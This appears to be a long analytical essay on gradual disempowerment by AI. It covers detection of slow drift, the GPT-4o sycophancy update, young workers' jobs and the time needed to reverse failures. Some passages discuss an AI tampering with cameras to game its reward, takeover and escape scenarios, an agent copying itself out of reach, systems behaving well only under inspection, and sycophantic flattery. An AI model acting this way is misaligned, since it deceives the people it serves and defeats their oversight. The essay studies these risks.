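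*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a type of company for AI agents, responds to the worry that such companies could hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues, however, that people can formally keep those powers but lose the ability to use them. If a regulator treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypasses it, its staff get less practice and become less able to challenge the AI's next decision. Neither paper provides evidence of which outcome is more likely.

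Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear failure of either prediction would suggest that AI has fewer limits than they believe, but it would not show that institutions adopt AI quickly. The early warning system they are planning could help test that more directly, because it would identify when AI agents become capable enough to transform a field. If agents crossed that threshold in legal work, for example, and most law firms let them run cases within a year, the barriers to adoption would be much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think. They acknowledge that their thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

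If a series of AI harms kept getting worse even though officials had recognised them and had the power to stop them, that would be evidence that institutions cannot adapt. Fast adoption of AI would not settle whether they can.

### Whether the damage would be permanent

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. One can accept Kasirzadeh's claim that harms accumulate, and even that they could cause a collapse, without accepting that humanity would never recover.

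Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many different places and circumstances, so some could probably adapt even after a severe disaster. To recover, the survivors would need only enough capacity for a viable future, and would not have to rebuild today's institutions or technology.

Showing that a collapse would be existential requires several further premises. AI must cause harm that spreads widely, people must fail to stop it, the resulting catastrophe must be large enough to threaten civilisation, and attempts to preserve what is left or to recover must also fail. The loss of human influence requires a different argument, in which people hand over important authority, lose meaningful influence as a result, and lose every realistic means of getting it back. Each step in either argument needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that delegation alone doesn't establish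 a loss of influence, because people may still be able to replace an AI system or change its operating rules.

An invented example shows how demanding the last premise is. Suppose that people have lost control of their society, and that $r_k$ is their chance of regaining it in decade $k$ if they have not done so already. The probability that they never regain it is

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$$

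If humans who have lost control to AI have a 10% chance of regaining it in every decade, the probability that they are still without control after 500 years is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Recovery is very likely in the long run, provided that nothing else destroys them first. But if the chance halves every decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the probability that they never recover is about 81%. Showing that the loss of control would be permanent therefore requires showing that recovery would keep getting harder or would be impossible from the start, not just that it would be difficult.

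Such failures could become harder to correct if a ruling group's surveillance technology improves, or if people gradually lose skills they no longer use. Past recoveries provide only limited reassurance, because they happened in societies that still needed people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

Repeated attempts to take work back from AI could show whether recovery was becoming harder. A hospital might, for example, be able to return to human scheduling within a day this year, but need a month in five years' time and be unable to do it at all in ten. If the same thing happened in power companies, courts and armies, it would be hard to argue that the damage was recoverable. The case that the damage was permanent would be weaker if such attempts became cheaper and quicker with practice.

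### Whether a slow failure would end suddenly

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording misled readers about how the story ends. A Vox article, for instance, had described the first scenario as human irrelevance, in which people become agents of the machines they created. Shulman wanted it to be clear that AI systems would end up controlling overwhelming military force, and that people could not fight back even if they united.

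Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to his second scenario, in which AI systems seek influence, but he thought failure would come before such an army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a war. He was more doubtful that the first scenario, in which AI pursues flawed measures, would involve armies early on. He thought companies could probably train AI to avoid killing people, for example by rewarding it for actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

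Shulman pointed out that Christiano had described how an AI system trained in this way could tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he was describing the problem, not making a prediction. In the outcome he considered most typical, people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to come close, and to avoid blatant failures such as tampered cameras for quite a long time. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow "shortly later", perhaps within about a year, mostly because technology would by then be advancing extremely fast.

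They therefore agreed more about the ending than their first comments suggest. Christiano conceded that the first part of his essay was misleading, because the slow phase might seem very brief to an onlooker. If machines had by 2050 built a structure around the sun to capture its energy, he remarked, it is not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He had focused on the slow phase because it contained the last chance to prevent disaster.

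Shulman also doubted that the slow phase would last. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media that maximises clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected people either to keep control or to lose nearly all of it, although he could imagine a mixed outcome in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's remained under human control.

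Davidson similarly argued in 2025 that millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could work on alignment for years while a gradual failure unfolded. Moderately misaligned AI would then probably become better aligned, unless it sabotaged the work, in which case the problem would again be one of AI seeking power. He allowed that this misalignment might persist if society solved the technical problem but chose not to make AI truthful. The strongest evidence against both arguments would be a long period in which AI could do most alignment research yet remained slightly misaligned, with people neither correcting it nor losing control.

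O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took the idea of instability further in *Paths to failure* (2023). They proposed the "singleton attractor hypothesis", which holds that all AI systems will eventually converge on a single utility function, or way of ranking outcomes. They also distinguished four situations by how independently AI acts and whether one power dominates.

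| | Many powers | One dominant power |
|---|---|---|
| **AI depends on people** | The world today | A company or state rules with AI's help |
| **AI acts independently** | Many AI systems take control, and society may break down | One misaligned AI system rules |

O'Connell and colleagues consider only one outcome stable, in which a single AI system is in control. They argue that if several AI systems can improve themselves, the one that improves fastest will overtake the others and have no reason to cooperate with them, because it can acquire any skill they have. If a company or state dominates first, its leaders will rely on AI for more and more decisions until they are figureheads. If this argument is right, a creeping failure would be one of several routes to the same AI takeover.

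The argument about cooperation overlooks that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. A stronger AI system would prefer conquest only if it could easily seize its rivals' resources. The leader also might not stay ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan say that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI capabilities within months. The hypothesis would look wrong if rival AI systems kept improving rapidly for many years without any of them gaining a decisive lead. Convergence alone also doesn't imply a bad outcome. O'Connell and colleagues reach that conclusion by assuming that people will build uncontrollable AI before they know how to give it good goals.

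A gradual failure might not run its course undisturbed, because people could cause an abrupt ending themselves. Jedlička calls a sudden social break that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI a "social singularity". He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the same way, people who expected to lose their jobs or their freedom to AI might revolt before it could take either.

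### What the sceptics would do instead

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because AI takeover and AI-assisted coups are more urgent for now, and because researchers will understand the problem better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help them. This is reasonable for work on solutions but not for measurement, because researchers who want to know in 2036 whether officials have become less able to overrule AI will need records of how often officials overrule it now.

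If accumulated harm is grave but recoverable, governments should still reduce it, though they would have less reason to prioritize it over extinction risks. Spending on backups, food reserves and staff who can work without AI would be particularly valuable, because it makes recovery from a collapse more likely whatever the cause.

If a slow failure is only the prelude to a takeover, the choice between working on alignment and preventing the slower harms depends on what makes the takeover possible. Shulman's argument supports working on alignment, because people with well-aligned AI could reverse those harms afterwards. Preventing them would still be worthwhile if, as Bales argues, a divided society is less able to resist an AI system that tries to seize control.

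O'Connell and colleagues want to halt development of some kinds of AI until someone can show beyond reasonable doubt that a system's goals are beneficial. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In their 2026 article, they say a restriction needs a stronger justification if it rests on harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also doubt that governments could enforce a ban on dangerous capabilities, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. They would instead build defences throughout society, so that some protection remains if one fails.

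## Whether slow or hidden harm can be detected in time

Most of the sceptics' arguments rely on people noticing a harm while they can still do something about it. This is easiest when something breaks at a known time and place, as when a power grid fails. A creeping failure may have no such moment, and a fast hidden failure can happen without anyone seeing it. In both cases, people have to find the harm in time without an obvious event to show them where to look.

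### Salience, attribution and measurement

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, by the computer scientists Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu, gives three reasons why accumulating harm is hard to see. It doesn't attract attention, it is hard to attribute to a cause, and it is hard to measure. Their argument is about harm from repeated use of AI, but fast hidden failures are hard to see for the same reasons.

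Anyone can copy a dangerous answer from a chatbot and send it to the company, but there is no such way to report a user's slowly shrinking willingness to consider other views. Li, Jiang and Liu imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. After many such conversations, the user may find it harder to take any other interpretation seriously, yet a reviewer who read any one of the replies would approve it. Every safeguard that judges one step at a time has this weakness. A fast hidden failure is hard to notice for a different reason, because everything seems to work. The companies that installed a backdoor overnight would also have got the new features they expected.

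Harm is difficult to attribute when it has several plausible causes. If a user becomes more isolated while relying on an assistant, the assistant may be isolating them, their isolation may be leading them to rely on it, or both. A hospital that adopts AI and cuts staff in the same year will struggle to tell which change increased its mistakes. When a failure is hidden, investigators may settle on the wrong cause, for example by blaming a data theft on a weak password when the thieves used a backdoor.

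Measuring what a chatbot writes is fairly simple, because testers can define a bad answer and count how many appear. Researchers who want to measure a change in a person or an institution have to choose an outcome, a starting point, a length of time and a size of change that matters. An average can hide a small group that is doing badly, but researchers who search through dozens of small groups will probably find one that appears, by chance, to be doing badly.

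Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They object in particular to the inference that a system is safe for sustained use if testers find no unacceptable reply in a sample. Testing long conversations doesn't solve the problem if the testers judge only the last answer. Organisational routine also contributes to the neglect, because a manager can assign a failure with a clear record to a team to reproduce and fix, but a concern that takes a year to investigate doesn't fit that routine well.

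Li, Jiang and Liu accept that the thesis is a reason to look for slow harm, not evidence that it exists. People often ask for advice because they want to change, and studies of AI companions have found that users temporarily felt less lonely after using them. Anyone who claims that a trajectory is harmful therefore has to name a bad outcome and show that AI use contributes to it.

### A drift that an alarm misses

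An invented example shows how a steady change can escape an alarm. Every month, a hospital asks its doctors to read some scans without AI and scores their mistakes. Before the hospital adopted AI, the average score was 0, and the scores varied from month to month with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1. As the doctors lose practice, the average rises by 0.05 a month. Ignoring the ordinary variation for now, the score in month $t$ is

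$$x_t = 0.05t.$$

The hospital's alarm sounds if a month's score is at least 3 higher than the mean of the previous ten months. Those ten months are on average 5.5 months in the past, so the difference is always $0.05 \times 5.5 = 0.275$, and the alarm never sounds, however bad the doctors become. If the hospital instead compared each score with the average from before it adopted AI, the alarm would sound in month 60.

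A cumulative-sum test is faster because it adds up small excesses instead of waiting for a large one. It keeps a running total $S_t$, which starts at 0 and changes every month according to

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5).$$

The 0.5 allows for small fluctuations. A month adds to the total only if its score is more than 0.5 above the old average. A good month reduces the total, though never below zero. The test signals a problem when the total reaches a limit, here 5.

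For the first ten months the score is no higher than 0.5, so the total stays at 0. Month 11 adds 0.05, month 12 adds 0.10, and so on. By month $10+m$ the total is

$$S_{10+m} = 0.05 \times \frac{m(m+1)}{2},$$

which is 4.55 in month 23 and 5.25 in month 24. The test therefore signals after two years, when the score is only 1.2 above the old average. In any single month, the hospital would see a score that high about one time in nine by chance.

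Detection is fast partly because the baseline is fixed. If the hospital instead compared each month with the average of the previous ten, the difference would always be 0.275, which is less than the allowance, so the total would never rise above zero.

Real scores are noisy, which makes the detection dates uncertain and causes every test to produce false alarms. A bad month on top of the drift can trigger the fixed-baseline alarm early, and there is a better than even chance that this will have happened by month 31. The cumulative test would also signal several months earlier or later than month 24. The table gives the average frequency of false alarms when nothing is wrong, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from month to month.

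| Test | Month of signal, without noise | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 above the mean of the previous ten months | Never | About 470 months |
| 3 above a fixed baseline | 60 | About 740 months |
| Cumulative sum, limit 5 | 24 | About 930 months |
| Cumulative sum, limit 4 | 23 | About 340 months |

If the data were noisy, the alarm based on the previous ten months would sound about once every 210 months during the drift. But it would be no more likely to sound after fifty years of decline than after one.

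Lowering the cumulative test's limit from 5 to 4 brings detection forward by a month but nearly triples the false alarms. With a limit of 5, a single hospital would get one false alarm every 930 months, which is no great burden, but a health ministry watching 1,000 such scores would get about one a month. With a limit of 4, the ministry would get about three a month. Staff have to investigate each one, and they may look less carefully after repeatedly finding nothing. Bad months also tend to come in runs in real data, which makes false alarms more common than the table's figures.

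Detection is in time only if it comes while the harm can still be reversed. If the last doctors who could train others to read scans unaided retired in month 40, the cumulative test would leave 16 months to act, and the fixed-baseline alarm would probably leave less time or come too late. Neither method would show why the score had risen. The hospital might have started treating more difficult cases.

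A test can't detect the harm if the hospital measures the wrong thing. If the hospital counted only the mistakes doctors make while using AI, its score might improve every month while their unaided skill declined. A more sensitive test would detect the improvement sooner but still miss the decline. Fast hidden failures can escape detection for the same reason. A company that records only whether its software runs will see no change at all when someone installs a backdoor.

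### How quickly people get used to a change

People who judge by memory seem to use something like the hospital's moving average. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how fast people come to regard unusual weather as normal. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and for each county and week counted those that mentioned the weather. They compared these counts with local temperatures, using 1981–1990 as a fixed reference period and adjusting for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of users.

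People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but this effect faded quickly. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold no longer prompted extra posts in counties that had experienced it for more than five years in a row. The effect seemed to fade even faster for heat, although that result is less precise and comes only from humid places.

A fading reaction would be good news if it meant people had adapted, for instance by buying warmer coats. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect showed no sign of fading after five to ten years, although people had stopped remarking on the temperature.

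The results suggest that people's idea of normal weather comes from the weather between two and eight years earlier. If $T_y$ is the temperature in year $y$, the baseline is

$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\, T_{y-k},$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are largest for the most recent years. As in the hospital, a steady trend produces a constant surprise. If the temperature rose by 0.04 degrees a year, it would always be between 0.08 and 0.32 degrees above the baseline, even after fifty years, when it had risen by 2 degrees. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. On average, 26% of years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

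The study measures what people post, which is not quite the same as what they notice. Someone may know that summers have become hotter and see no point in saying so again. The study also covers only ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. However, in a preliminary analysis of differences between counties, they found that belief in climate change was associated with temperatures relative to the shifting baseline, even after they accounted for warming since the 1980s.

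Global warming is also an example of successful detection. Scientists compared temperatures with fixed historical periods, so they could see the trend whether or not the public did. Detecting AI-related harm as clearly would depend on having similar records from before AI was adopted. People were recording temperatures long before they worried about the climate, but few organisations have a comparable record of how well their staff worked before AI.

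### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar preference among Claude's users.

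Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour. In an A/B test, in which some users try a new version while others keep the current one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the update.

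The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, about three days after the start, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The failure was not creeping, nor was it inconspicuous, since OpenAI recognised the problem while it could still act. A sceptic could fairly cite this as a case in which correction worked.

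Users noticed ChatGPT's increased flattery after release partly because the change was sudden, and people who had used it the week before could tell the difference. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery in twenty small monthly steps, users would have compared each version with one that was nearly as flattering. A/B tests would not have helped, because each would have compared the new version only with the current one. Each step might have looked like a small improvement in user satisfaction.

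In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over testers' misgivings even when the scores are good. A test for sycophancy will catch this fault if it returns. Giving testers' judgement more weight is the more general remedy, because it might catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. It will also raise false alarms, and OpenAI's account does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

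### A gap without an agreed cause

A change can be visible in data long before anyone knows what caused it, as a current dispute about young workers shows. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

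Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed young workers therefore ended up with

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with their peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, so there were no mass layoffs to attract attention.

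Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so an analyst who looked only at totals would have seen a mild slowdown at most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. They also compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth in a separate sample of firms that goes back to 2018, and adjusted the result for other differences between the jobs.

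| Adjusted for | Relative change in jobs, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for education is disputed. The adjustment is right if the pandemic damaged students' education, because graduates may then be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

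The size of a measured decline also depends on the baseline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between the start of the pandemic and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Someone who measured from the peak would count all 30 as decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of a temporary boom, and count the remaining 17 as a real fall below the level of 2018 and 2019.

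In *The Broken Ladder*, the economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer remote work as a rival to AI in explaining the fall in junior hiring. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work predict similar falls in the proportion of new hires who are junior. An occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure had a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they included both measures in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

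The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. The correlation between the rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work is a plausible cause because managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance, so they prefer people who already know the job.

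Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler also define "junior" by position and work history, whereas the payroll analysis uses age.

Other evidence has not settled the matter. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm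 to those in jobs exposed to AI.

Researchers at two branches of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have emphasised different causes of rising unemployment among young people. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling* (2026) reports that researchers at the New York branch attribute 64% of that rise, or about 0.4 percentage points, to remote work. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reports that researchers at the St. Louis branch attribute about a third of the recent rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different groups and periods. Growing demand for AI skills is also different from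 AI replacing people.

The strongest evidence that AI caused the decline is that it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll records with data from Anthropic on how people use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment declined in jobs where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but showed no clear decline in jobs where they used it to assist their own work. Remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. The strongest evidence against a large national effect comes from the American Community Survey, a government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

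The causes may also be connected. Deming suggests that remote work prepared office jobs for AI by breaking them into tasks that a machine can handle. If so, it may not be possible to divide the gap cleanly between the two, and an analysis that holds remote work constant could hide some of AI's effect.

Researchers have detected a change within a few years but have not traced it to a cause, and the two diagnoses require different responses. Lambert and Schindler regard theirs as more hopeful, because companies can learn to train beginners remotely. Waiting for an agreed answer also does harm, because the gap is growing. It rose from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, by the measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use. The gap is nowhere near a catastrophe in itself, but today's beginners are the experts who would have to check AI systems' work in twenty years.

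### What each remedy could reveal

Long-term studies of users are the most direct way to find slow harm to individuals. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that single-session tests are poor at detecting regret, hardening beliefs and growing reliance, because these develop over many conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu describe two longer studies. In one, three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. In the other, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant differences between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the study could not determine whether heavy use was the cause or a symptom.

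A study lasting a few weeks may be too short to detect slow harm. If AI use worsened some outcome by 0.05 standard deviations a month, a one-month experiment would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. After a year the difference would be 0.6 standard deviations, and 44 people in each group would be enough. But in a longer study, participants drop out and companies replace the model halfway through. It also requires researchers to keep intimate conversations for a year, and Li, Jiang and Liu warn that monitoring for harm must not become an excuse for surveillance.

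Such studies, like the ratings of Claude's conversations, provide little evidence about the society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Researchers also cannot easily find a comparison group once nearly every employer, school and ministry uses AI.

Detecting society-wide drift calls for indicators with a fixed baseline. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now updates the payroll results every month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they want continuous measurements instead of occasional snapshots. The indicator can show whether the employment gap grows, stabilises or reverses, even while economists argue about the cause.

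An indicator's past values need to be recalculated each time its method is revised, or its baseline will shift. An earlier version of the paper reported a 13% decline as of July 2025, using a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The current version uses a simpler measure and reports 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also recalculated the old figure with the simpler measure and got 15%, so the gap grew by 4 points, not the 6 points that comparing 13% with 19% would suggest.

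Fixed indicators can reveal a creeping failure only if someone records a quantity that it changes. They are nearly useless against a fast hidden failure, which may be over before the next monthly update.

Incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems causing harm, are well suited to sudden, visible failures because each entry needs an event, a date and a system to blame. Comparing reports of similar accidents from different places can also reveal a hidden flaw that many systems share. But a firm that hires two fewer graduates each year has no incident to report, and neither does a manager who approves every recommendation an AI system makes.

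Slow harm may enter a database only when it ends in an emergency. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* cites families who describe weeks of increasing reliance on a chatbot, withdrawal from other people, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes followed by a call to emergency services. It is rarely possible to point to one disastrous reply. A database that recorded only the emergency would omit the weeks that led to it, as well as users who were equally dependent but never reached a crisis. Li, Jiang and Liu recommend letting people report a sequence of conversations without having to identify a single offending sentence. This would help if the user or a relative had recognised the pattern.

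A database cannot include a failure that nobody has noticed. Nobody could have reported OpenAI's breach of the Medicare website until the company searched its own records. A small number of entries is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the number may rise only because people have become more willing to report failures.

Audits are the best of these remedies for hidden faults because auditors can look for problems that nobody has reported. An auditor could check how often managers overrule an AI system, ask doctors to read scans unaided, search a software update for a backdoor, or compare several banks' lending systems for a shared flaw. More frequent audits would not solve the separate problem of systems that behave well only when they recognise an inspection.

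Audits are also likely to miss rare faults. If a system fails in one case in 10,000, an auditor who examines 300 randomly chosen cases has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. A single audit also shows only how the system performs at that time. To detect a creeping failure, auditors must repeat the same checks and keep the old results, so that they can compare the tenth audit with the first as well as the ninth.

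An audit's timing determines which hidden faults it can catch before they cause harm. With annual audits, a fault exists for six months on average before anyone could find it. That is soon enough to notice doctors losing a skill over several years, but to catch a backdoor that thousands of companies would install overnight, someone has to inspect the update before its release.

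## Whether a failure that has been noticed can still be reversed

People who detect a failure still have to decide what to do about it and then do it. Both steps take time, so people can notice a failure years before it becomes irreversible and still act too late.

### A time budget

Let $D$ be the detection delay, $d$ the time people take to choose a remedy, and $r$ the time they need to carry it out. If the point of no return comes a time $T$ after the harm begins, people can avert the catastrophe only if

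$$D + d + r < T.$$

Even a failure that everyone has noticed can break this condition. People have to choose the remedy by time $T - r$, so they have to start a ten-year remedy at least ten years before the deadline.

In an invented example, a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid and stops training engineers to run it by hand. The last engineer who can teach this skill will retire in year 30. In year 12 the regulator notices that too few engineers could take over in an emergency. Nobody disputes this, but the ministry and the power companies spend eight years arguing about who should pay to train new ones. Meanwhile teachers keep retiring, so training gets slower. If it starts in year $x$, suppose that the number of years it takes is

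$$r = 6 + 0.3x.$$

Training that began in year 12 would have finished before year 22. Training that begins in year 20 would take 12 years, until year 32, two years after the last teacher retires. Each year spent arguing delayed the finish by 1.3 years, and year 18 was the last chance to start in time, when the grid was still working perfectly. A real deadline would be less sharp, because a half-trained workforce is better than none.

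A fast failure can turn out better than a slow one if it is stopped in time. Suppose an AI agent under test at a software company gets onto the internet and starts breaking into other companies' servers. Within three hours, it would copy itself onto machines its developers can't reach. The company's monitoring alerts staff after 20 minutes. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. They can't, so they cut the connection, which takes another 5 minutes. They have stopped the agent after 55 minutes, without needing to know what it was doing.

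OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This response would be too slow for a harm that became irreversible in ten minutes. The rule might also fail in a crisis. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, a post about possible AI disasters, points out that a large shock could break the monitoring, distract the people responsible for it, or produce more problems than they can handle.

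OpenAI's rule stops an activity unless somebody shows that it is safe, whereas with slow failures the activity usually continues while people argue. The government in the example could have decided in advance to halt further automation whenever the number of qualified engineers fell below a set level, unless the regulator showed within a year that the count was wrong. That would have cut the decision time from eight years to one, although frequent false alarms would make such a rule expensive.

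### Why people may not stop in time

In most of the slow scenarios, people could physically stop anything the AI systems do. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* considers why they might not turn the AI off. Events may move too fast by the end, and competition and dependence could prevent a response before then.

As in Critch's story, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose its customers to a less cautious rival without slowing anyone else down. The same worry applies to AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks.

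Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, introduced in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when other companies are least likely to stop.

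Dependence on AI makes a failure slower to reverse. Individuals can decide not to use a technology, but removing AI from a society that relied on it everywhere might be as hard as ending all use of fossil fuels. People may also need the failing system to replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it. For example, if the AI system that ran the power grid also scheduled the repair crews, switching it off would delay repairs.

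The people who benefit from a system may resist a remedy, and they often decide whether to adopt it. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* quotes an artist whose work on game characters went from several weeks to two or three days after an image generator arrived. The artist hated the change, but the boss saved time and money, and a colleague was happy to type prompts all day. The artist alone could do little about this. If ordinary people also lost political leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, even a majority would struggle to overrule the beneficiaries.

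### Whether doctors lose the skill to work without AI

Fixing a failure also takes longer if people can no longer do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Polish doctors lost skill in this way. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

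Four clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

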